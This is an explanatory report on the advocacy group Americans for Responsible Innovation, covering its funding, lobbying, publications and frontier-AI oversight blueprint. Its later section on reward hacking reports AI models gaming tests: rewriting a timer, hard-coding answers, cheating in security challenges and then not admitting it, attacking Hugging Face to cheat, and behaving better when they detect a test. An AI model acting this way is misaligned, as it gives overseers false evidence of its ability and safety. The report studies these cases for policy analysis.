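# Americans for Responsible Innovation: Policy Reports, Explainers and Other Publications

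## What is Americans for Responsible Innovation, and what does it publish?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, D.C. It lobbies the US government on artificial intelligence and publishes research reports, short explainers and online guides. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, and Eric Gastfriend, who had founded a health technology startup, set it up in late 2023. Carson is its president and Gastfriend its executive director. ARI launched publicly on March 6, 2024, with *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024), which named three areas of work: national security, current harms such as algorithmic bias and election interference, and "emerging risks" that could grow as AI improves.

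ARI describes itself as bipartisan. Its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* sets out the group's principles, which include keeping America's lead in AI, regulating according to risk and avoiding regulatory capture, where rules end up serving the companies they govern.

### Legal form and money

ARI is a 501(c)(4) organization, a type of nonprofit that is free to lobby but whose donors get no tax deduction. Its sister organization, the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI), is a 501(c)(3) charity, so its donors may be able to deduct their gifts, but the law restricts its lobbying and political activity. According to CRI's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy*, ARI pushes specific bills, while CRI does policy research, education and "issue promotion". The two are separate legal entities that may share resources under a formal agreement.

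In practice, research and lobbying were not divided so cleanly between the two groups, at least in 2024. CRI, the charity, had no employees that year. It took in $4.63 million and spent about $954,000, including a single $935,000 grant to the Aspen Institute, according to its tax return on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit filings. Carson and Gastfriend were officers of both groups. ARI, the lobbying group, had eight staff and its own research program, and the research reports appear under its name.

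ARI's own 2024 return, also on Siviq, is the best source on its finances. Revenue rose from about $500,000 in 2023 to $5.24 million in 2024, when expenses were $2.59 million. However, donors had pledged but not yet paid $3.1 million of that revenue, and ARI ended the year with only about $30,000 in net assets free of donor restrictions. Its program spending was $1.36 million on advocacy and lobbying, $542,000 (about a quarter of the total) on policy research, and $180,000 on communications and coalition work.

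ARI's donors are only partly public, because the public copy of the return omits their names. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has confirmed two large grants, which it filed under its work on risks from advanced AI. It recommended $3 million over two years for ARI in *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*, and the same amount over the same period for CRI in *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support*. ARI also names Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and several individuals, including both founders, but gives no amounts. At the launch, Carson and Gastfriend wrote that individuals funded the group, but foundations and other organizations now pay for a good part of its work. ARI still accepts no money from for-profit corporations or non-US entities.

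### Lobbying and campaign money

ARI lobbies through its own staff and outside firms. In the third quarter of 2024, it reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses to the U.S. Senate (2024). Its two in-house lobbyists were a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and a former chief economist of the Senate homeland security committee. They lobbied on subjects including the annual spending bill for the Commerce Department. The outside lobbyists listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* had worked for Democrats such as Joe Manchin and Republicans such as Todd Young, so ARI's hiring gives some support to its claim to work with both parties.

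For the years since, a rougher total is available. Legis1, a site that compiles lobbying data, puts ARI's spending at $2.81 million since April 2024. But its breakdown by firm doesn't match the tax return, so the total is best read as an order of magnitude. Legis1 lists $140,000 for the firm Navigators Global, while ARI reported paying it $240,000 in 2024 alone. In January 2026 ARI added another firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, which registered with the Clerk of the House of Representatives as its lobbyist.

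ARI reported no campaign activity for 2024, but it now has a political action committee, which can give money directly to candidates. The committee took in about $163,000 from January 1 to June 3, 2026, and gave $107,000 to candidates and other committees, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

Readers can easily confuse this committee with Public First Action, a separate and much larger 501(c)(4) that Carson also co-founded. Public First Action has ties to three political action committees of its own and says it has raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Of that, $20 million came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. None of this is ARI's money, and ARI's rule against corporate donations does not cover it. Still, readers of ARI's proposals for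 regulating AI developers should know that its president helped found a group that takes money from one.

### The kinds of publication

ARI's website sorts its output under four headings: Statements, In the News, Research and Policy Bytes. Letters, memos and online tools appear among the news items or on separate websites.

Research reports are ARI's longest publications. Most are PDFs with a named author, page numbers and notes, and they usually address one policy question and argue for recommendations. ARI says in its tax return that its research is for policymakers and their staff, the policy community and the public, but the subjects suggest that the reports are mainly for congressional aides considering legislation.

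Policy Bytes are short web articles that come out faster than ARI's research reports and follow the news more closely. They have covered topics including the White House's AI Action Plan, AI note-taking in medicine, the theft of AI models and military wargaming. They are easier to read than the reports, and several explain a technical event to people without technical training. As an example of the proportions, ARI's author page *Iskandar Haykel* lists eight Policy Bytes and three research reports from 2024 to 2026. The two series overlap, and a June 2025 piece arguing that state AI laws may encourage people to use AI tools appears in both.

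ARI also sends letters and memos directly to officials. Early in Donald Trump's second term, it released two policy memos, one for the new administration and one for the 119th Congress. It has also organized joint letters, though its role in these is hard to separate from CRI's. *Center for Responsible Innovation*, a recommendation by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, credits the two groups together with letters to Congress about federal AI safety work, the largest of which had 90 signatories.

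ARI's responses to government consultations are written for an even narrower readership, the agency that asked. ARI announced one on proposed contract language for federal purchases of AI. It may also list such advice among its research reports, as it did with a July 2025 paper for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on carrying out an executive order about biological research.

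The Statements section holds press releases, in which ARI endorses bills, responds to votes and publishes polls. The ARI news list includes a release on the Senate's passage of the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which ARI had endorsed, and one on a poll of Republicans about negotiating with China over AI. Press releases are the least useful of ARI's publications as evidence, but they are the best place to find its position on a given day.

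Finally there is a standing list of positions, ARI's *Our Priorities*, with 26 recommendations in five groups. Most are a single sentence, such as a requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA, or legal protection for employees who report dangers at AI companies. Two recur in nearly everything ARI writes about Congress:

- ARI wants Congress to strengthen and "codify" the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that went by the name US AI Safety Institute until 2025. To codify it is to write it into statute, so that an administration can't abolish it on its own. One bill that would do this, the American Leadership in AI Act, comes with $10 million for the center, according to ARI.
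- ARI opposes federal preemption of state AI laws until strong federal rules exist. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. In 2025 both chambers of Congress advanced proposals to limit state AI rules, and ARI's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) objected that the moratorium would sweep away state protections without putting federal ones in their place.

### What the research covers

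As of August 20, 2026, ARI's *Research* page had 13 reports. The table sorts them by subject and gives the dates on that page.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier oversight | *Transparency in Frontier AI* (April 6) | *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 10) |
| State law | *Federal Preemption of State Laws* (June 12); *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools* (June 20) | |
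| AI agents | *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (August 18) | |
| Labor | *Assessing AI's Labor Disruption* (April 7); *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* (September 2) | |
| Gene synthesis screening | *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (July 9) | *Competitive Compliance* (January 28) |
| Autonomous weapons | | *Hands on the Trigger* (April 29) |
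| Children and chatbots | | *Growing Up With Chatbots* (June 15) |
| Data centers | | *Information is Power* (July 21) |
| Critical infrastructure | | *The Invisible Backbone* (August 20) |

ARI's dates, titles and author credits are sometimes inconsistent. ARI released the transparency report on January 10, 2025, three months before its date on the page. The PDF of the preemption report has June 6 in its file name, not June 12, and a different title on its pages. ARI credits *The Invisible Backbone* to Q Chaghtai on its research page but to Jessica Maksimov on its front page, *AI Policy Advocacy in the Public Interest*.

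The two reports in the top row concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "Most capable" is hard to define in law, so proposals often use the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. ARI's August 2026 blueprint sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A fixed threshold covers more models over time because training computation keeps growing. ARI cites on its front page an estimate from the research group Epoch that the computation used to train frontier systems has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it rises tenfold in about 19 months.

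The transparency report ranks seven well-known models on what their makers disclose. Safety frameworks and system cards, two kinds of company document, are important to that ranking and to much of ARI's later work. A safety framework is a published document explaining how a developer tests for severe risks and what it will do if a model crosses a stated threshold, such as tighten security. It applies to models in general, including future ones. A system card covers one model and reports its capabilities, its known risks and the tests the developer ran. An outsider can compare the two to check a company's promises against what it says it has done.

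The reports further down the table cover a wider range of subjects. The seven from 2025 cover five subjects, and most of them deal with questions that Congress or the White House had already raised: the moratorium on state laws, the executive order on biological research, and jobs. The six from 2026 cover six subjects, four of them new to the research series. In *Growing Up With Chatbots*, Maloney (2026) argues for national safety benchmarks for minors. *Hands on the Trigger* argues for human control over autonomous weapons, and *Information is Power* calls for more disclosure of how much electricity data centers need. *The Invisible Backbone* argues for treating the AI sector as critical infrastructure, which would include it in federal arrangements for sharing information about threats.

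With only 13 reports, a single gap may not mean much. ARI published no new research reports on state law, agents or labor in 2026 up to August 20, but it kept writing about the federal framework in Policy Bytes. The military was not a new interest either, since that series had already covered it in 2024. Still, the change in focus also appears in how ARI describes its work. The founders' first area of work was "current harms", with bias and elections as examples, while the front page now has "Protecting Americans", which covers children, companion chatbots, scams and privacy.

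ARI's standing priorities do not yet cover autonomous weapons, children's use of chatbots or critical infrastructure status. They do include easing permits so that data centers can be built faster, and monitoring data centers for large clusters of computing power. ARI addressed the effect of data centers on a town's electricity bills later, mostly through one of its online tools.

### The map, the playbook and the missing bill tracker

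That tool is the Data Center Playbook, a website ARI launched on June 30, 2026. It has separate field guides for voters, lawmakers, county officials and nonprofits that want a say in where data centers go, and is the one ARI product whose main readers are outside Washington. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Data Center Playbook for Local Advocates and Lawmakers* describes guides built around cases in which residents or officials got more disclosure, won local benefits or fended off a bad deal. The site also has research on costs and benefits, whose main conclusion is that data centers can bring substantial tax revenue and jobs, but only where governments require transparency, make developers pay for the infrastructure they need and secure enforceable benefits.

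The other tool, the Global AI Defense Policy Landscape, is an interactive map from spring 2026. It covers only military and defense policies, in 45 countries, under five headings: procurement, ethics, safety and security, interoperability, and adoption. A timeline shows when each policy took effect, and ARI plans to update the site every quarter. MacKenzie reports in *ARI releases new map tool to track global AI defense policies* that much of the existing policy is nonbinding guidance or political signaling, and that even close allies lack common standards.

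ARI does not appear to publish a tracker of AI bills in Congress or the states, though other organizations do. Its press releases cover individual bills, mostly ones it supports or opposes. The *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data, monitors legislation in all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the territories, and separates bills mainly about AI from those that mention it as a tool in another field. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on August 3, 2026, summarizes active bills in Congress by subject.

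## What would ARI's proposals for frontier AI require?

ARI's proposals have become much more demanding. In 2024 it asked Congress to protect a government office that worked on voluntary standards. By August 2026 it wanted a regulator that could order a company to stop developing a model.

### From voluntary standards to mandatory review

The 2024 campaign was mild enough for AI companies to join. On July 29, ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, asked the leaders of two congressional committees to write the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) into law. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) lists more than 45 signatories, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), which also signed, put the number at 50. Much of the signatories' argument was that businesses were holding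 back from AI because they worried about the risks of using it, and that trusted standards would help.

A second letter that year, with over 60 signatories, came after committees had advanced two bills to authorize the institute, the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) in the House. In ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, Carson called authorizing the institute the "single most important AI policy" that Congress could pass before the end of the year, but Congress passed neither bill.

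In March 2025, ARI (2025) responded to the White House's call for ideas for its AI Action Plan with 26 recommendations. Most of those aimed at frontier developers would bind only companies that wanted government business. Labs with federal contracts would have to show that their models had safeguards against helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. For sensitive contracts, they would also have to let intelligence agencies test their defenses against hackers. Incident reporting would be voluntary.

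ARI asked for more after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, whose risks ARI discussed in its article *After Mythos*. Following reports that the White House might screen frontier models before release, Carson wrote to President Trump on May 11 to welcome the idea. In that letter, ARI (2026) proposed testing models for hacking ability and for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Developers would have to pass these tests to get federal contracts, and would have to report to the government under the Defense Production Act. Carson also wanted Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could fine companies.

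ARI then released its framework for federal AI governance on August 10. In *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, Rocco quotes Carson comparing AI companies with automakers, banks and drug companies, which already have to follow federal rules. The framework's proposed rules are fairly similar to those for banks.

### Who is covered

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Carson's May letter had a looser test, which a developer could meet either by spending $100 million a year on compute for training frontier models or by earning $500 million a year in revenue from AI products and services.

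Changing "or" to "and" lets some companies out. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text that it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about four more. Take an invented company whose largest model has 400 billion parameters and trained on 40 trillion tokens:

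6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose that this company spent $150 million on training compute last year and earned $600 million from AI. It would meet both criteria in the May test, although one would be enough, provided that the government counts its models as frontier models (Carson did not define the term). The blueprint would exempt the company because its model falls 4% short of the compute threshold. If the model had 500 billion parameters, the same training would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the blueprint would cover the company.

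ARI doesn't explain the change, even though Carson had argued in May that dollar thresholds capture frontier investment better than compute alone. The blueprint concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for capability" because, as algorithms improve, a model trained with less compute may match today's best. ARI proposes that the regulator review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually, with CAISI's help, define frontier models by what they can do. Until then, the invented company could have a model as capable as a covered rival's but no obligations to the regulator.

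Companies can apply the numerical test to themselves, which is an advantage ARI points out in *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account from August 31 of a company called Unicorn AI operating under the blueprint. The story also includes many deadlines and staffing details that the blueprint lacks.

ARI also wants to keep compute away from China. In autumn 2025 it sent the Trump administration a memo against exporting Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced, arguing that such sales would trade away America's technological edge. ARI had already pointed out in its 2025 comment that the export rules don't stop foreign users from renting American chips through the cloud. It backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services, and wanted cloud companies to check who their customers are. ARI endorsed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which targets smuggling.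 These measures could slow foreign developers that a US regulator has no power to inspect.

### Standards that can only rise

Under the blueprint, each covered developer would publish a safety framework that deals with five risk domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations
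- autonomy, which includes misalignment and loss of control

The developer would have to set out its tests and thresholds for each domain, explain why the tests are good enough, and say when it will notify the government. One named officer would be responsible for the whole framework.

California, New York and Illinois already require safety frameworks, but ARI objects that none of these laws ensures the frameworks are any good. ARI therefore proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards and update them periodically. The regulator would consult developers, CAISI and independent researchers, but decide on the standards itself.

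The minimum could never fall. The regulator could add risk domains but not remove any, because the original five would be in the statute. It could relax a technical requirement if safety research made that possible, but only if the public kept at least the same margin of safety. ARI wants such a strict rule because, it says, companies have not kept their own promises. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which ARI published shortly before the blueprint, accuses each of the three leading developers of having "walked back or worked around" its safety commitments in the past two years.

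The Unicorn story shows how the minimum would rise. Federal testers get further than Unicorn's own staff in using its new model for hacking, and the regulator later requires all developers to use a better testing method, giving them 60 days to revise their frameworks. This is an easy case because the new method is plainly stricter. It would be harder to decide whether a cheaper test leaves the same margin of safety as an older one, and ARI offers no way to measure that margin.

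### Two kinds of check

Government examiners would check whether a developer does what its framework promises (compliance) and whether the framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy). For example, a company that promises to test for bioweapons risk once a year, and does, is compliant, but its framework is inadequate if the federal standard requires a test before every release. Private examiners might one day take over much of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy, because those judgments help shape the next set of standards.

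One group of examiners would test the models, and a second would follow the company's safety practices over the long term, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. ARI wants both because each can catch what the other misses. The testers can find that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while the second group can discover that the company never ran its tests. In the Unicorn story, 10 to 12 federal examiners work at the company permanently, with access to its internal test results and records of who raised which concerns.

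The private examiners are independent verification organizations, firms that the government would accredit separately for each risk domain. ARI says that no healthy market for them exists yet, so it would bring them in by phases:

1. The government conducts every examination.
2. In each domain, the government and one accredited organization both examine the developer, which chooses the organization.
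3. Two accredited organizations examine the developer in each domain. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

A domain could move to a later phase only after an official such as the Secretary of Commerce certified that there were enough accredited examiners. Even in the third phase, the government would keep doing some of the examinations to keep its staff competent. ARI is unsure whether this market will ever develop, and the plan would still work if phase one lasted forever.

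### Stopping a model

Most halts would occur under the developer's own framework, which must include the conditions for stopping development or deployment. The emergency power is for unforeseen dangers that the standards don't cover. Senior officials in offices named by statute could order a company to pause development, internal use or release. They could also order specific safeguards or recall a model already in use.

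An emergency order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period, whose length ARI does not specify. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was occurring or imminent.

ARI proposes that if a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment should halt until they settle it. The emergency power has the most elaborate safeguards, but this rule may matter more in practice. ARI attaches no 72-hour limit to it and doesn't mention a judge. In the Unicorn story, such a dispute takes a few weeks even though the company gives in quickly. A company that thought the examiners were wrong might wait much longer.

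### Reports on automated research

ARI's proposals would give automated AI research its own reporting system on top of the usual checks. A 2026 Policy Byte on the subject, *Keeping Pace with the Frontier*, also proposes an early warning system. ARI is concerned that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress beyond society's ability to adapt, though it calls the size of the effect uncertain. Faster progress could also make the blueprint's standards out of date before the next review.

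The reporting system copies the rules for public companies, which file quarterly financial reports and disclose major events in between. Each developer would report every quarter on how much of its research it has automated, and any material change within four business days of discovering it. The filings would rely on figures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a human reviews. Companies' estimates of hours saved would only supplement these figures. ARI would leave the detailed measurement rules to the regulator.

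Outside researchers support the premise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. It also noted that the new transparency laws don't focus on this subject.

### State law, liability and expiry

The blueprint would preempt state law only to a limited extent. If a federal rule covers the same conduct as a state rule and protects the public at least as well, a company that follows the federal rule has satisfied both. Otherwise the state rule still applies. For example, if a state required companies to report accidents within one day and the federal deadline was three days, companies would have to meet the one-day deadline.

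This would leave states more authority than ARI's earlier list of minimum conditions, which would have let Congress take over some narrow functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risks, if the federal framework was strong. It also fits with ARI's 2025 report against a moratorium on state laws.

Following the federal rules would not protect developers from lawsuits. Passing an examination would not give them immunity or allow courts to presume that the developers had acted properly. Verification organizations could get some protection while the government was examining the same domain, but would lose it as their own examinations became the main ones.

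The whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Before that, the Government Accountability Office would review how each part had worked.

### How the rival proposals differ

The sharpest disagreement is over who can stop a release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise. CAISI could only recommend changes, so the company would decide whether to release the model. The company would also have to publish the findings and its response.

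Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would let the government block a model, but only under narrow conditions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), there would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. ARI's emergency power has no such list of causes and no minimum number of victims. Under ARI's plan, but not Anthropic's, a foreign manipulation campaign might justify an order if the harm was severe enough.

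Safety advocates attacked the Anthropic draft. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic promised a revision, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law.

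Unlike ARI, OpenAI would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks, and Anthropic's draft would displace some state AI laws. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft from September would also override state laws, though it would let the federal government block unsafe models.

The disagreement was clearest over the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) sets out the sponsors' case for the draft. They shared ARI's interest in independent verification organizations, and the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI. But it would have "federalized" the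 frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general still able to enforce the federal version. Carson told ArcaMax that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake". The drawback of ARI's position is that a company could still face stricter rules in some states than in others, which the sponsors and OpenAI want a federal law to prevent.

### Objections to the blueprint

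ARI's plan needs many skilled examiners from the start. In the Unicorn story, Unicorn is the twelfth company to come under the rules. If each of the twelve has a resident team of 10 to 12, that makes 120 to 144 people, not counting the specialists who test the models. The blueprint calls for dedicated funding and special hiring powers, perhaps those of a national laboratory, but doesn't include a budget. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the Obernolte-Trahan draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. That is ten times the sum in a bill ARI supports to codify the center.

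ARI replies that the government can sustain the expertise but probably not the volume of work, and that private verifiers can eventually help with the volume. But there are no private verifiers in phase one. OpenAI's plan is better on this point because CAISI would have to build up its staff before evaluations became mandatory.

**Developers could choose their own verifiers.** A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to go easy on its client. ARI's safeguards against this are quite thorough. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Verifiers would rotate, and staff would face limits on moving between verifiers and developers. A second examiner would cover the same domain, and any marked difference between the two would prompt a review. Anthropic's draft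 is much looser and lets labs pay evaluators directly if the payment doesn't depend on the result. Under ARI's plan, a lenient verifier could still attract more clients, up to the revenue cap. A September 2026 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would avoid this by having a neutral clearinghouse assign the auditors.

**The filings on automated research would be secret.** Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that rapid automation could catch both the public and the government unprepared, but confidential filings mainly help the government. ARI answers that the details are commercially sensitive. It would require public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus an annual industry-wide report. Companies would not face penalties solely for truthful disclosures, which should make the filings more candid. But an industry-wide figure could hide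 one company that was far ahead of the rest, probably the one people would most want to know about.

**The checks would delay releases.** In *The Frontier Scenario*, Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before it plans to use a new model internally. Federal testers then get 30 days with the model, the same length as the voluntary review in Trump's June 2026 executive order. They can get more time only for cause and with a written request. If they find nothing, Unicorn can start using the model internally. The model needs another check before public release, but the story doesn't include a timetable for it.

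ARI also argues that the real alternative is worse for companies. In June 2026 the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, without publishing criteria for either decision. A 30-day limit is better for a developer than an open-ended hold. But it makes the shortage of examiners more serious, since an understaffed team is more likely to reach day 30 without finding anything.

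### Since September 2026

ARI does not appear to have published an analysis of the leaked Anthropic bill or the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On November 24, the newest analysis on ARI's front page was the Unicorn story from August.

ARI probably considers the accord inadequate. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, and its safety commitments are voluntary. In May, when the White House was considering its executive order, Carson had said in an ARI statement that "voluntary commitments will not cut it." Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight, and ARI makes much the same complaint about safety frameworks.

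## How does ARI explain technical risk to readers without technical training?

In most of its technical explainers, ARI starts with a particular case, compares the technology to something familiar, acknowledges that no fix is complete, and ends with policy recommendations. This approach works well for readers new to the subject, but the explainers contain some errors, and many of the recommendations could apply to almost any AI risk.

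### Reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, without doing what the task's designers wanted. ARI's *Reward Hacking* (June 2025) opens with a test of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR asked o3 to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 rewrote the timer so that the program always appeared fast.

ARI traces this behavior to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage in training "reasoning" models. The model tries many approaches to a problem, an automatic test checks each result, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. ARI compares this to teaching a dog to sit. The dog runs, jumps and barks until it happens to sit, and the trainer gives it a treat for that result rather than for each small movement. Similarly, a coding model gets its reward when its code passes the tests,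 however it did so.

The comparison with dog training leaves out how checking the result can go wrong. A trainer can see whether the dog is sitting, but an automatic test checks only what its author thought to measure. ARI's second example shows this problem. Anthropic asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a program that could solve a whole category of math problems, and checked the program on four of them. Claude wrote a program that could only give the right answers to those four.

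Later in the article, ARI wrongly writes that o3 "was trained to write faster code". In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) describes the incident as part of METR's evaluation of early versions of the models. METR was testing o3, not training it, so cheating earned the model no reward. OpenAI did train o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and the model may have learned similar tricks during that training, but METR's result can't show that.

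The difference between cheating in training and cheating in a test matters for policy because the first can teach a model to cheat more, while the second gives the evaluator a false picture of what the model can do. CAISI separates the two problems on a page published by its parent agency, NIST, and uses the term "reward hacking" only for cheating in training. It also counts any unintended solution to a test as cheating, even if the model broke no explicit rule, because the score no longer measures what it was meant to measure.

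ARI tells readers that reward hacking is infrequent but omits the figures given in the system card. METR detected it in roughly 1% of all o3's task attempts. On one task, speeding up an operation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate for that task could plausibly be between about 9% and 40%. METR did not think the results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk.

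These figures would have been especially useful because ARI then cites the sterility standard for medical devices, which allows one failure in a million. A 1% rate is 10,000 times higher, although cheating on a benchmark is far less serious than infecting a patient.

### From the timer to the banks

The article's last documented example is Claude 4, which ARI uses to show that developers can reduce reward hacking. Sometimes Anthropic only had to tell the model not to do it, but in other cases it had to hide the test cases or change the scoring. ARI then states two predictions as facts, that developers can never close every loophole and that more capable models are more likely to find them.

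ARI then gives hypothetical examples. A model trained to make money online might turn to fraud or cybercrime, and a model that audits its own successors might make them only look safe. In the longest example, several large financial institutions use the same AI system to report their risks. The system learns to satisfy the risk limits by hiding that the institutions all hold the same hard-to-sell assets, and they fail together when the market falls.

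ARI calls this example "extreme", which is fair, because the banks would have to depend on one system and reward it for staying within the limits, and their auditors and regulators would have to miss the problem. ARI offers no evidence for any of these conditions. It compares the result to the 2010 Flash Crash and its $1 trillion loss, but markets recovered most of that loss the same day.

### What later tests have found

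ARI was right that reward hacking would persist. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had given five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking challenges with clear rules, and that all five had cheated. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked.

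ARI's description of reward hacking as happening "infrequently" is out of date for at least some tests. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one coding benchmark. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites this finding in a review of the evidence written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

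*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's rate of exploiting them in one setting did not predict its rate in another. The numbers above therefore don't show that models have become 14 or 80 times worse since o3. A comparison within one family of models is more informative. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. This supports ARI's account of the cause, though only for one family.

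ARI's other claims have a mixed record:

- **More capable models cheat more.** This is unsettled. Rogero cites two studies that generally found this, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third that found the opposite.
- **Prompting can help.** It doesn't always. Rogero reprints a METR table from June 2025 in which a model reward hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. ARI cites the same METR post in its notes but tells readers only that prompting worked "in certain cases".
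- **Reward hacking could lead to cybercrime.** It since has, though not in the setting ARI imagined. In July 2026 OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

Developers can apparently get the reward-hacking rate of the newest models very low, at least on some tests. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

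However, a low rate may mean only that a model behaves better when it detects a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to take a shortcut. The model did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The author did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, it would support ARI's warning that future models may only appear safe.

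### Interpretability

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model and why it produces a given output. ARI's *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025) introduces it through WordNet, a database of relationships between words that people recorded by hand. It records, for example, that "car" and "automobile" are synonyms, that a dog is a kind of animal, and that a wheel is part of a car. Anyone can look up why two words are connected. A language model picks up associations from trillions of words, such as the tendency of "jelly" to follow "peanut butter and". Nobody wrote these associations down, and the model stores them mixed together.

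The contrast is clear but a little unfair, since WordNet is a reference work and doesn't decide anything. A simple rule-based program, such as one that approves loans, would have been a better comparison, because people can read its rules too and it can make mistakes that someone has to explain.

ARI next explains that a model represents meaning by converting each word into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's direction stands for the meaning and its length stands for how strong it is, so "very sarcastic" and "lightly sarcastic" point the same way but differ in length. Words with related meanings have similar vectors.

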